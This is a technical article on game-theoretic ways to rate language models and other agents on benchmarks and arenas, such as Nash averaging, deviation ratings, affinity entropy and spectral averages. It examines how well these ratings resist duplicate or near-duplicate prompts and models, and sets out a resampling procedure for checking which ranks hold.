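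The protection extends to mixtures of listed models. Suppose a new entrant forwards each prompt at random to one of two models already listed, so that its expected score on every task is the average of theirs. Marris and colleagues prove that its rating is then the average of their ratings, and that no other rating changes.

The researchers illustrated this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which both players lose 8 points if they choose the same option, and the payoffs for winning are unequal. Plain averages ranked rock first, but when the researchers filled the table with strategies that mostly played paper, the averages ranked scissors first. Deviation ratings tied all the strategies in both cases. These ratings changed only when the range of strategies changed. For instance, when every strategy played scissors rarely or never, the cycle disappeared and paper deserved a high rating.

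### Impossible tasks and lucky guesses

The three-player game also repairs the earlier example in which one impossible task made all agents tie.

| | task 1 | task 2 | task 3 | task 4 | Nash average | deviation rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent A | 90 | 80 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| agent B | 60 | 50 | 40 | 0 | 0 | −30 |
| agent C | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 | −60 |

A is at least as good as the others on every task, so the referee assigns A to both model players. A model player who commits to B then loses 30 points on any of the first three tasks, and one who commits to C loses 60. Task 4 gets no weight because it would only make these losses smaller. Marris and colleagues prove more generally that an agent never gets a lower rating than one it matches or beats on every task.

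Adding 10 points to every agent's score on one task also has no effect, because the payoffs depend only on differences between agents. The same change did alter the Nash average of the three-task table. Multiplying a task's scores by 10 does have an effect, because it makes the differences between agents on that task ten times as large, so an evaluator still has to put tasks on comparable scales.

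A lucky guess still has too much influence. If C gets 1% on task 4 and the other two get nothing, the deviation ratings of the raw scores are −0.65 for A and C and −1.15 for B. That is better than the Nash average, which put C first alone, but one percentage point has still lifted the weakest agent into a tie for first place, because C is now the best at task 4.

### An entropy that counts copies once

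Liu and colleagues use a slightly different game, where they call the two model players the king and the rebel. The king's payoff runs from −1 to 1, depending on how strongly a judge prefers the king's answer to the rebel's. The prompt player gets the absolute value of that payoff. The rebel gets the negative of the king's payoff, but it loses a full point if it picks the same model as the king.

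Without this penalty, both model players could settle on the same model, leaving the prompt player with no two models to separate. Something similar happened with X and Y, where the referee always assigned the same model to both players. A model's published rating is the king's gain from switching to it at the chosen equilibrium.

To choose the equilibrium, Liu and colleagues introduce affinity entropy. For a mixture x of a player's strategies, it is

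H(x) = (1/p) × [1 − Σᵢ ((Ux)ᵢ)^(p+1)]

where p is a constant between 0 and 1, set to 1 in their experiments. The matrix U comes from a table K of similarities between strategies. An entry of K is 1 for exact copies and close to 0 for strategies with very different results. Dividing each column of K by its length gives U when p is 1. (For other values of p, the length is a (p+1)-norm.)

The similarity between strategies i and j is

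K_ij = exp(−D_ij / (2σ)²)

D_ij is the squared difference between the player's payoffs for strategies i and j, averaged over everything the other players can do. Here σ is a width, not the referee's distribution, and it sets how quickly similarity falls as payoffs diverge.

The list with A once and B four times shows how this works. Let a be the weight on A and b the total weight on the four copies of B, and suppose A and B have a similarity of zero. Each column for B contains four ones and has length 2, so each of the four entries of Ux for B is b/2. With p = 1,

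H = 1 − a² − 4 × (b/2)² = 1 − a² − b²

This is highest when a and b are both 1/2, no matter how b is divided among the copies. The maximum is 1/2, the same as with one copy of B. If the formula ignored similarity, H would be highest with 1/5 on each entry, and the copies of B would again get 4/5 in total.

Liu and colleagues use the mixture with the highest affinity entropy as a target and offer two ways to get from it to an equilibrium. The first reaches a Nash equilibrium by penalising players for moving away from the target, finding the equilibrium of the penalised game, then lowering the penalty in small steps and solving again after each one. The second selects the coarse correlated equilibrium closest to the target, which is a convex problem and easier to solve.

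Applying this method to X and Y reveals a weakness in the similarity table. Tasks 1 and 2 have opposite results, but they separate X from Y by the same amount, so the prompt player gets the same payoffs from both. D is therefore zero, and the entropy counts all ten tasks as copies of one task. Every mixture of tasks then has the same entropy, including one with 90% of the weight on the nine versions of task 1. Starting from that mixture, the first method ends with X rated 0 and Y rated −0.8.

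Computing the similarity between tasks from the king's payoffs would avoid this. The nine versions of task 1 would share half the weight, and X and Y would both rate 0. The definition of affinity entropy allows any similarity table, so this is a small change. The change probably makes little difference when there are many models, because two prompts are unlikely to separate every pair of models by the same amounts while favouring opposite models.

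### Tests on LiveBench and Atari

Marris and colleagues applied deviation ratings to language models' scores on 18 tasks from the LiveBench benchmark, using data from August 2024. Plain averages and Elo gave almost identical ratings. Deviation ratings put Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o in a four-way tie for first place.

The four models that shared first place had different strengths. Claude did well on code generation, Gemini on summarising, GPT-4o on a task called "connections", and Llama on a group labelled only "other". A reader choosing a model for coding would learn more from this breakdown than from the tie.

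This test didn't add any copies, so it illustrates the ratings without testing their resistance to duplicates. That resistance rests on the proof.

They also rated 20 Atari agents, including Agent57 and others much stronger than those in the 2018 study. Agent57, MuZero and a version of R2D2 tied for first in the three-player game. R2D2 did well on Solaris, Agent57 on Pitfall, and MuZero on Asteroids and Beam Rider. The two-player game of agents against tasks produced a four-way tie on the same data. The human baseline ranked 18th by plain average but seventh in the three-player game, because it did relatively well on games that were hard for most programs.

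Another experiment tested whether selecting strategies by their ratings leads to better play. Each player in a game started with eight random strategies, which were repeatedly rated, and the worst quarter was replaced with new random ones. The measure of progress was how much any player could still gain by deviating in the full game. In a three-player version of a simple poker game, which is zero-sum, selection by plain averages and selection by deviation ratings both reduced this gain. In a negotiation game called Sheriff, which isn't zero-sum, only selection by deviation ratings did. This fits Liu and colleagues' simulation of developers trying to improve their ratings, but two small games with random replacements are very different from model development.

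### Up to 500 adversarial copies

Liu and colleagues tested resistance to copies directly, using the 500 Arena-Hard prompts and answers from 17 models from 2024 or earlier. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged every pair of answers to each prompt eight times, four in each order, for a total of 544,000 judgments across 136 pairs of models.

Before any copies were added, the equilibrium rankings mostly agreed with Elo, though a few models differed by one or two places. Gemini 1.5 Pro came first, tied with GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo under the coarse correlated equilibrium. The Nash equilibrium separated the three.

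The researchers then added up to 500 copies of existing prompts, mostly those on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did worst. Its Elo rank had fallen sharply by 250 copies, but both kinds of equilibrium ratings kept it in first place even with 500. A control run that used Shannon entropy instead of affinity entropy didn't give stable rankings, so the protection came from affinity entropy and not just from using an equilibrium. The researchers also tested copies with small random changes, which the proof doesn't cover.

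A copied prompt had the same rating as its original because it separated the models equally well, but it tended to get less weight than its rating alone would suggest. Prompts with low ratings usually failed to separate the strongest models. A small group of prompts had most of the influence on the models' ratings, so a reader need not inspect all 500, but errors in those few are more serious.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether their choice among the 128 randomised equilibria was reasonable. For each equilibrium, they calculated what a player would earn by following it while the others followed different ones. The equilibrium their method selects was the least risky for the players as a group. Low risk is a sensible criterion for players who can't coordinate, but it doesn't show that the resulting model ratings are the most useful for readers.

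The experiment's main weakness is that Gemini 1.5 Pro was both the only judge and the top-ranked model, and language models may prefer their own answers. Liu and colleagues warn against reading the results as an objective assessment of the models. A biased judge doesn't undermine the comparison between rating methods, though, because they all used the same judgments and only the Elo ratings changed when copies were added.

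Liu and colleagues also broke the ratings down by opponent. The three tied models did best against other models from their own families, for example GPT-4o against other GPT models. They speculate that developers choose which models to release by comparing them with their own earlier or smaller ones. The pattern might also reflect the judge's taste, but results from a single judge can't show whether it does.

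### The need for a full table

Both methods need a result for every combination of models and prompt. Arena doesn't have these results, because a visitor's prompt normally produces one vote on one pair, and 300 models form 44,850 pairs. Marris and colleagues therefore used LiveBench, where every model attempts every task.

With 17 models and 500 prompts, scoring each answer separately requires 8,500 scores, and the payoffs are the differences between two models' scores on the same prompt. If a judge has to compare the answers in pairs instead, that requires 68,000 comparisons, before any repetition to reduce noise.

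The calculation also grows quickly. With 17 models and 500 prompts, the referee has 144,500 combinations to choose from, and deviation ratings could take up to 534 rounds, one for each choice of each player. Marris and colleagues recommend roughly halving the number of variables by using the symmetry between the two model players, and merging combinations with identical effects on the gains. They ran their experiments on ordinary processors with GLOP, a free linear-programming solver. Small numerical errors can build up because each round depends on the previous ones, and they found that rounding to 14 decimal places prevented problems from tiny differences. Liu and colleagues report that their methods can handle tens of thousands of prompts and tens of models on ordinary hardware, but that larger games would be difficult.

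### Uses since 2025

Competitions can produce full tables more easily than open voting. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Kaggle platform where language models play chess, poker and Werewolf against each other. In Werewolf, eight players with secret roles try to identify the two werewolves among them, and a model's raw win rate depends partly on the roles it gets. The platform therefore rates ten models through a three-player game between two models and a role, using results from about 31,000 Werewolf matches. The ratings show how much each role contributes to a model's overall skill.

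Their solution is a maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium, so it lacks the guarantee of the two methods above. Marris and colleagues note that adding a clone changes how an equilibrium of this general kind distributes probability, which changes the ratings. The risk is smaller on a platform whose organisers choose the entrants, but the ten models include three from the Claude 4.5 series, and the chess ratings come from a Bradley-Terry fit, which copies can also distort.

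Evaluators can try such games without writing a solver by using *polarix*, a Python library that computes ratings at game-theoretic equilibria for an objective they define. The choice of objective deserves as much attention as the solver. For example, an objective that rewards prompts for separating models gives no extra weight to a common request that all the leading models handle equally well.

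An evaluator can also count copies once without setting up a game. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud, 2025) proposes weights for benchmark tasks that depend only on the distances between them, so that similar tasks share weight. In the example with X and Y, giving the nine versions of task 1 a combined weight of one half would return both averages to 0.5. However, an impossible task would keep its share of the weight, and the evaluator has to decide how to measure the distance between two tasks.

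## Near-duplicates and noisy results

The clone-invariance proofs for Nash averages and deviation ratings cover only copies whose results match exactly. On a real leaderboard, copies rarely match exactly, so in practice it matters how far a near-duplicate can move the ratings.

### A near-copy that does little harm

In the earlier cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with log-odds of 4.6. Two exact copies of C get a weight of 1/6 each. If C₂ instead beats C₁ by log-odds of d, with all the other results unchanged, C₂ does at least as well as C₁ against every agent. No equilibrium then gives C₁ any weight, however small d is, and A, B and C₂ get 1/3 each.

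A, B and C₂ still rate 0, and C₁'s rating is

4.6/3 − 4.6/3 − d/3 = −d/3

If C₂ beats C₁ 52% of the time, d is 0.08, and C₁'s rating falls by 0.027, or about 5 Elo points. A change in the weights is therefore poor evidence that a near-copy has distorted the ratings.

Ma and colleagues judge their estimated equilibria by how much the best reply gains against the mixture and by how well the agents with weight above 0.001 overlap with those in a reference equilibrium. These measures would disagree here if C₁ and C₂ were really identical and only noise made their results differ. The mixture without C₁ would still be unbeatable, but it would miss one of the four agents in the maximum-entropy equilibrium.

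### A small change that moves a rating a long way

Balduzzi and colleagues give an example with a much worse outcome. They start with a three-agent cycle and add e times a purely transitive table, which produces these log-odds:

agent 1 over agent 2: 1 + e

agent 2 over agent 3: 1 + e

agent 1 over agent 3: 2e − 1

| e | 1 beats 2 | 2 beats 3 | 1 beats 3 | weights of 1, 2, 3 | Nash averages of 1, 2, 3 |
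|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 27% | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.49 | 82% | 82% | 49.5% | 0.497, 0.007, 0.497 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.51 | 82% | 82% | 50.5% | 1, 0, 0 | 0, −1.51, −0.02 |
| 1 | 88% | 88% | 73% | 1, 0, 0 | 0, −2, −1 |

As e passes 1/2, agent 2's rating drops from 0 to about −1.5, a fall of about 260 Elo points, although its own win rates have hardly changed. When e is below 1/2, agent 3 beats agent 1 and completes the cycle, so all three agents tie. When e is above 1/2, agent 1 beats both others and Nash averaging gives it all the weight. Agent 2's wins over agent 3 then no longer count towards its rating, which depends only on its heavy losses to agent 1. Under a plain average of log-odds, agent 2 would score 0 throughout.

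Suppose agents 1 and 3 have met 201 times, and agent 1 leads by 101 votes to 100. If one voter had chosen the other answer, agent 2 would have tied for first place instead of finishing last by a wide margin.

At exactly e = 1/2, agents 1 and 3 draw, and there are many equilibria. Agent 2's rating can be anything from 0 to −1.5, depending on how much weight agent 1 gets. A jump like this can happen only at a table whose equilibria give different ratings, because as tables approach a given table, their equilibria can only approach equilibria of that table. If those all give the same ratings, a small enough change in the results changes the ratings only slightly.

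This also protects against near-copies. Adding an exact copy to a table with a single equilibrium doesn't change the ratings, so adding a close enough copy barely changes them. How close the copy must be depends on the table. With e at 0.49, a change of just over 0.02 in the log-odds between agents 1 and 3 is enough to cause the jump.

### What the continuity theorem promises

Balduzzi and colleagues list continuity as a property of Nash averaging, but their theorem is about the equilibrium mixture, not the ratings. If every entry in the measured table Â is within ε of the corresponding entry in the true table A, then no agent has expected log-odds above ε, under A, against the mixture computed from Â.

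In the example, suppose the true value of e is 0.49 but the measured value is 0.51. The largest error in the table is 0.04. The computed mixture is agent 1 alone. Under the true values, its strongest opponent, agent 3, beats it by log-odds of only 0.02, so agent 1 is nearly unbeatable, as the theorem guarantees. However, agent 2's rating is wrong by 1.51. Balduzzi and colleagues call the property "quite weak" and acknowledge that equilibria can jump.

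The theorem is useful for finding a team of agents that no opponent can beat by much, but it provides little information about agents below first place on a leaderboard.

For benchmark data, noise can't change the value of the game (the rating that the leaders share) by more than the largest error in any score. But the largest error tends to grow with the number of scores, and noisy copies add many scores.

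Suppose a benchmark contains 100 versions of one task, and the best agent's true success rate is 80% on each. With 400 attempts per version, each recorded score has a standard error of 2 points, so the lowest of the 100 will be about 75% on average. If the runner-up's true rate is 70%, the task player puts all the weight on the version where the best agent happened to score lowest. The best agent then gets a rating of about 75 and the runner-up about 70, which cuts the lead from 10 points to about 5. Exact copies would have left the best agent at 80. Pooling all the attempts before solving the game avoids the problem, because the pooled score has a standard error of only 0.2 points.

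### How many votes are enough

*A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) gives a formula for how many results are needed to estimate a whole table of win rates to a given accuracy. Twenty models form 190 pairs. For a 95% chance that every measured win rate is within 5 percentage points of the truth, the formula requires about 1,800 votes per pair, or roughly 340,000 in total. Even then, the only guarantee is that no model beats the computed mixture more than 55% of the time.

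Near-duplicates greatly increase the number of games needed for precise results. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) calculates how many games are enough to recover the output of AlphaRank, another game-theoretic rating method, with high probability. The number grows in proportion to 1/Δ², where Δ is the smallest difference between two payoffs that the method has to rank correctly. A difference of 0.01 therefore requires 100 times as many games as a difference of 0.1. For exact copies the difference is zero, so the formula gives no finite number.

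Another approach is to accept approximate equilibria. *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (2022) recommends a larger tolerance when payoffs are uncertain, because small changes in payoffs can greatly change the set of equilibria.

In the three-agent example, suppose we allow every mixture that no agent beats by more than 0.15, or 26 Elo points, and choose the one with the highest entropy. Agent 2's rating then falls only from about +0.01 to −0.01 as e rises from 0.49 to 0.51.

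With the tolerance, ratings are no longer exactly clone-invariant. When e is 0.51, adding an exact copy of agent 3 raises agent 2's rating from −0.01 to +0.15, or about 29 Elo points, because the entropy rule gives more weight to an agent that appears twice. Balduzzi and colleagues mention a similar trade-off for another smoothed version of Nash equilibrium, which is more stable but not invariant. An evaluator can keep both stability and invariance to exact copies by merging those copies before applying the tolerance, but near-copies remain a problem.

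### A test with near-copies of prompts

Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment on Arena-Hard prompts with near-exact copies. They added up to 1,000 copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly, and changed each copy's payoffs by random amounts between −0.01 and 0.01. Elo ratings became steadily more skewed as more copies were added. The equilibrium rankings were no longer perfectly stable, but the researchers report that they "degrade gracefully".

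However, the changes in the test were very small. Each payoff was the average of eight judgments on a scale from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.5, so moving one judgment by one step changes the payoff by 0.0625, six times the largest change in the test. Running the same judge twice on the same prompt could easily produce bigger differences than those tested, and real paraphrases would probably differ even more.

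It's also unclear how much affinity entropy, which is supposed to count copies once, contributed to the result. Liu and colleagues made its similarity measure very narrow, with a variance of 0.000001. If they drew the noise separately for each payoff, a noisy copy and its original would have a similarity of about 0.0002, where 1 means identical, so the entropy would count them as different prompts. The variance would need to be more than 100 times as large to give two noisy copies a similarity of 0.9. A wider setting might protect against more realistic near-copies, but it would also merge some prompts that really differ.

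### Spectral ratings

Similarity can also come from the text of the prompts, without any reference to the results. Kaisers, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Ratings*, use an embedding model to turn each prompt into a list of d numbers, scaled to length 1, so that prompts with similar meanings point in similar directions. A model's spectral average is a weighted sum of its scores, and the weight of prompt i is

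w_i = (1/d) × v_iᵀ C⁻¹ v_i, where C = Σ v_j v_jᵀ + γI

Here v_i is the embedding of prompt i, and C records how many prompts point in each direction. Prompts in crowded directions get less weight than isolated ones. The constant γ prevents directions with almost no prompts from having an extreme influence. When γ is very large, the ranking is the same as under a plain average.

Their smallest example has three unrelated prompts and five models. The table shows the effect of adding copies of prompt 3 when γ = 0.

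| | scores on prompts 1, 2, 3 | average | average with one copy | average with two copies | spectral average in all three cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Expert 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Expert 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Safe Generalist | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Peak Generalist | 0.8, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.57 |

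With a single copy added, Expert 3 ranks first by plain average, but the Peak Generalist still ranks first by spectral average. The method also reports each model's weakest and strongest directions. The Safe Generalist has the highest minimum, at 0.2, and the experts have the highest maximum, at 1.

When γ is above 0, exact copies have some effect, but it is limited. With γ at 1, two copies of prompt 3 raise Expert 3 from 0.17 to 0.25, while the other two experts stay at 0.17. Adding more copies can't raise Expert 3 above 0.33. Kaisers and colleagues prove a general limit on the effect of copies. With 768 dimensions and scores between 0 and 1, unlimited copies of one prompt can move a model's rating by at most 1/768, or 0.13 percentage points.

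Near-copies have no such limit, because each one points in a slightly different direction. Thousands of these small deviations add up and give the cluster weight in directions unrelated to its topic. Kaisers and colleagues simulated 100 ordinary prompts in 64 dimensions and added near-copies of one prompt, mostly 4 to 5 degrees away from it. A specialist in that topic overtook a better generalist after about 100 near-copies under plain averaging and about 10,000 under the spectral average.

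The simulation matched the theory, which puts the breaking point at about 1/s² near-copies, where s is the random deviation in each dimension. That number falls quickly as the copies become less exact, and at 20 degrees it is roughly 500.

Kaisers and colleagues then looked for duplicates in MMLU, using 14,042 of its questions and the results of 76 models. They found 106 questions that appear twice, 78 of them under both clinical knowledge and college medicine. To find near-copies, they measured the angle from each question to its closest neighbour and looked for the point where the angles became unusually small. This gave a cut-off of 27.4 degrees, and 740 questions fell within it, including the 212 in exact pairs. Pairs up to about 15 degrees apart differed in minor ways such as typing errors, while those between 15 and 27 degrees were looser rephrasings of related ideas.

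Spectral averaging had little effect on the ranking. With γ at 10, it reversed 21 of the 2,850 pairs of models relative to the plain average and left the top ten in the same order. Averaging by subject reversed 55 pairs. The choice of γ hardly mattered, since raising it from 0 to 10 reversed one pair and raising it to 1,000 reversed 12. So although MMLU is a widely used benchmark that contains duplicates, it isn't a demanding test of a method for handling them.

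Because the weights depend only on the prompts, adding a copy of a model can't affect any other model's rating. Noise in the results can't change the weights either, though it does in a Nash average. But a prompt's text can be a bad guide to what the prompt tests. Adding "not" to a question may barely change its embedding while reversing the correct answer, and two questions that share few words may test the same skill. Kaisers and colleagues acknowledge that any such errors in the embedding model carry over to the ratings.

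### When voters disagree

Near-copies are also a problem in training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers, fit a Bradley-Terry model to those choices, and use the fitted scores as rewards. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that the standard fit is not robust to approximate clones, meaning answers very similar to ones already in the data.

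Hays and colleagues explain how this result differs from their own. In their result, model developers gain from copies by luck, because votes are limited. This result applies when voters have different preferences, which makes the Bradley-Terry model wrong for the population as a whole, and collecting more votes doesn't help.

The earlier example with X, Y and Z can arise from combining the votes of two groups. Suppose 70% of voters strongly prefer X to the other two, 30% strongly prefer the other two to X, and both groups choose Y over Z 95% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fits each group's votes separately, but the combined votes give almost the same win rates as in that example, where adding a second copy of Z moved Y ahead of X. Adding a near-copy of Z would have the same effect.

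Procaccia and colleagues propose a weighted fit, which gives less weight to answers that are similar to others. For instance, if the two versions of Z each counted half, X would regain its original 41-point lead. They prove that the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones. When they approximated both fits with neural networks, near-copies affected the standard fit significantly more than the weighted one.

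Scores that are robust to copies can still misrepresent what people want. Procaccia and colleagues also prove that for any method of this kind there is a population whose average rewards are arbitrarily far from the method's output. One reason is that it is hard to tell from votes how strong a strong preference is. Voters will reject X almost every time whether they dislike it by 10 units on the Bradley-Terry scale or by 100, but the population's average reward for X is very different in the two cases.

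The weighted fit is easy to adapt to a leaderboard because it keeps the Bradley-Terry model and changes only how much each comparison counts. But the proof concerns answers used in training, and nobody seems to have tested the method on a public ranking of models.

### Checking which ranks hold

No method here removes the effect of near-copies altogether, so an evaluator should measure how much the ranking depends on them.

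1. Choose a measure of similarity. For prompts, it could be the angle between embeddings or the difference between models' results. For models, it could be their results or their origin, such as a shared training run. A measure that uses results has to allow for noise. With 200 votes on each evenly matched pair, the log-odds of two identical models against the same opponent typically differ by 0.2, so a threshold well below that would miss most true copies.

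2. Group everything within the threshold, pool each group's results and compute the ratings. Alternatively, keep the entries separate and make them share one entry's weight. Repeat this with no grouping, a strict threshold and a loose one. For questions like those in MMLU, 15 and 27 degrees would be reasonable values. Groups can form chains in which the two ends have little in common, so it's worth reading through the largest ones.

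3. Resample the data a few hundred times at each threshold and solve the game again from the beginning, using the same rule for choosing an equilibrium. Votes from one visitor aren't independent, and neither are near-copies of one prompt, so draw whole visitors or whole groups of prompts.

4. For every pair of neighbours in the ranking, record how often their order stays the same. Publish an order as settled only if it holds in, say, 95% of the samples at every threshold, and let the other pairs share a rank.

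Resampling is an established way to check equilibria. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey of games estimated from data, describes drawing new payoff tables from the recorded results and measuring how much a player could gain by abandoning the original equilibrium. Checking a leaderboard also requires recomputing the ratings from each new table, because a mixture can remain almost unbeatable while the ratings of agents below it change sharply.

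The three-agent example shows why a mean and a margin of error aren't enough. Agent 1 leads agent 3 by 101 votes to 100 and stays ahead in about 53% of the samples. Agent 2 rates about −1.5 in those samples and 0 in the rest, so its mean of about −0.8 is far from its rating in either case. The evaluator can safely report that agent 1 is at least joint first, but can't tell from the data whether agent 2 ties with it.

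Using any similarity measure brings back part of the human choice that Balduzzi and colleagues wanted to remove. However, the evaluator can make that choice once for a whole leaderboard, and readers can check it if the measure and thresholds are public. Whether to merge similar entries sometimes depends on the reader. A customer choosing an effort setting for Claude Opus 4.6 needs a separate entry for each setting, while someone comparing companies may prefer to count them as one.
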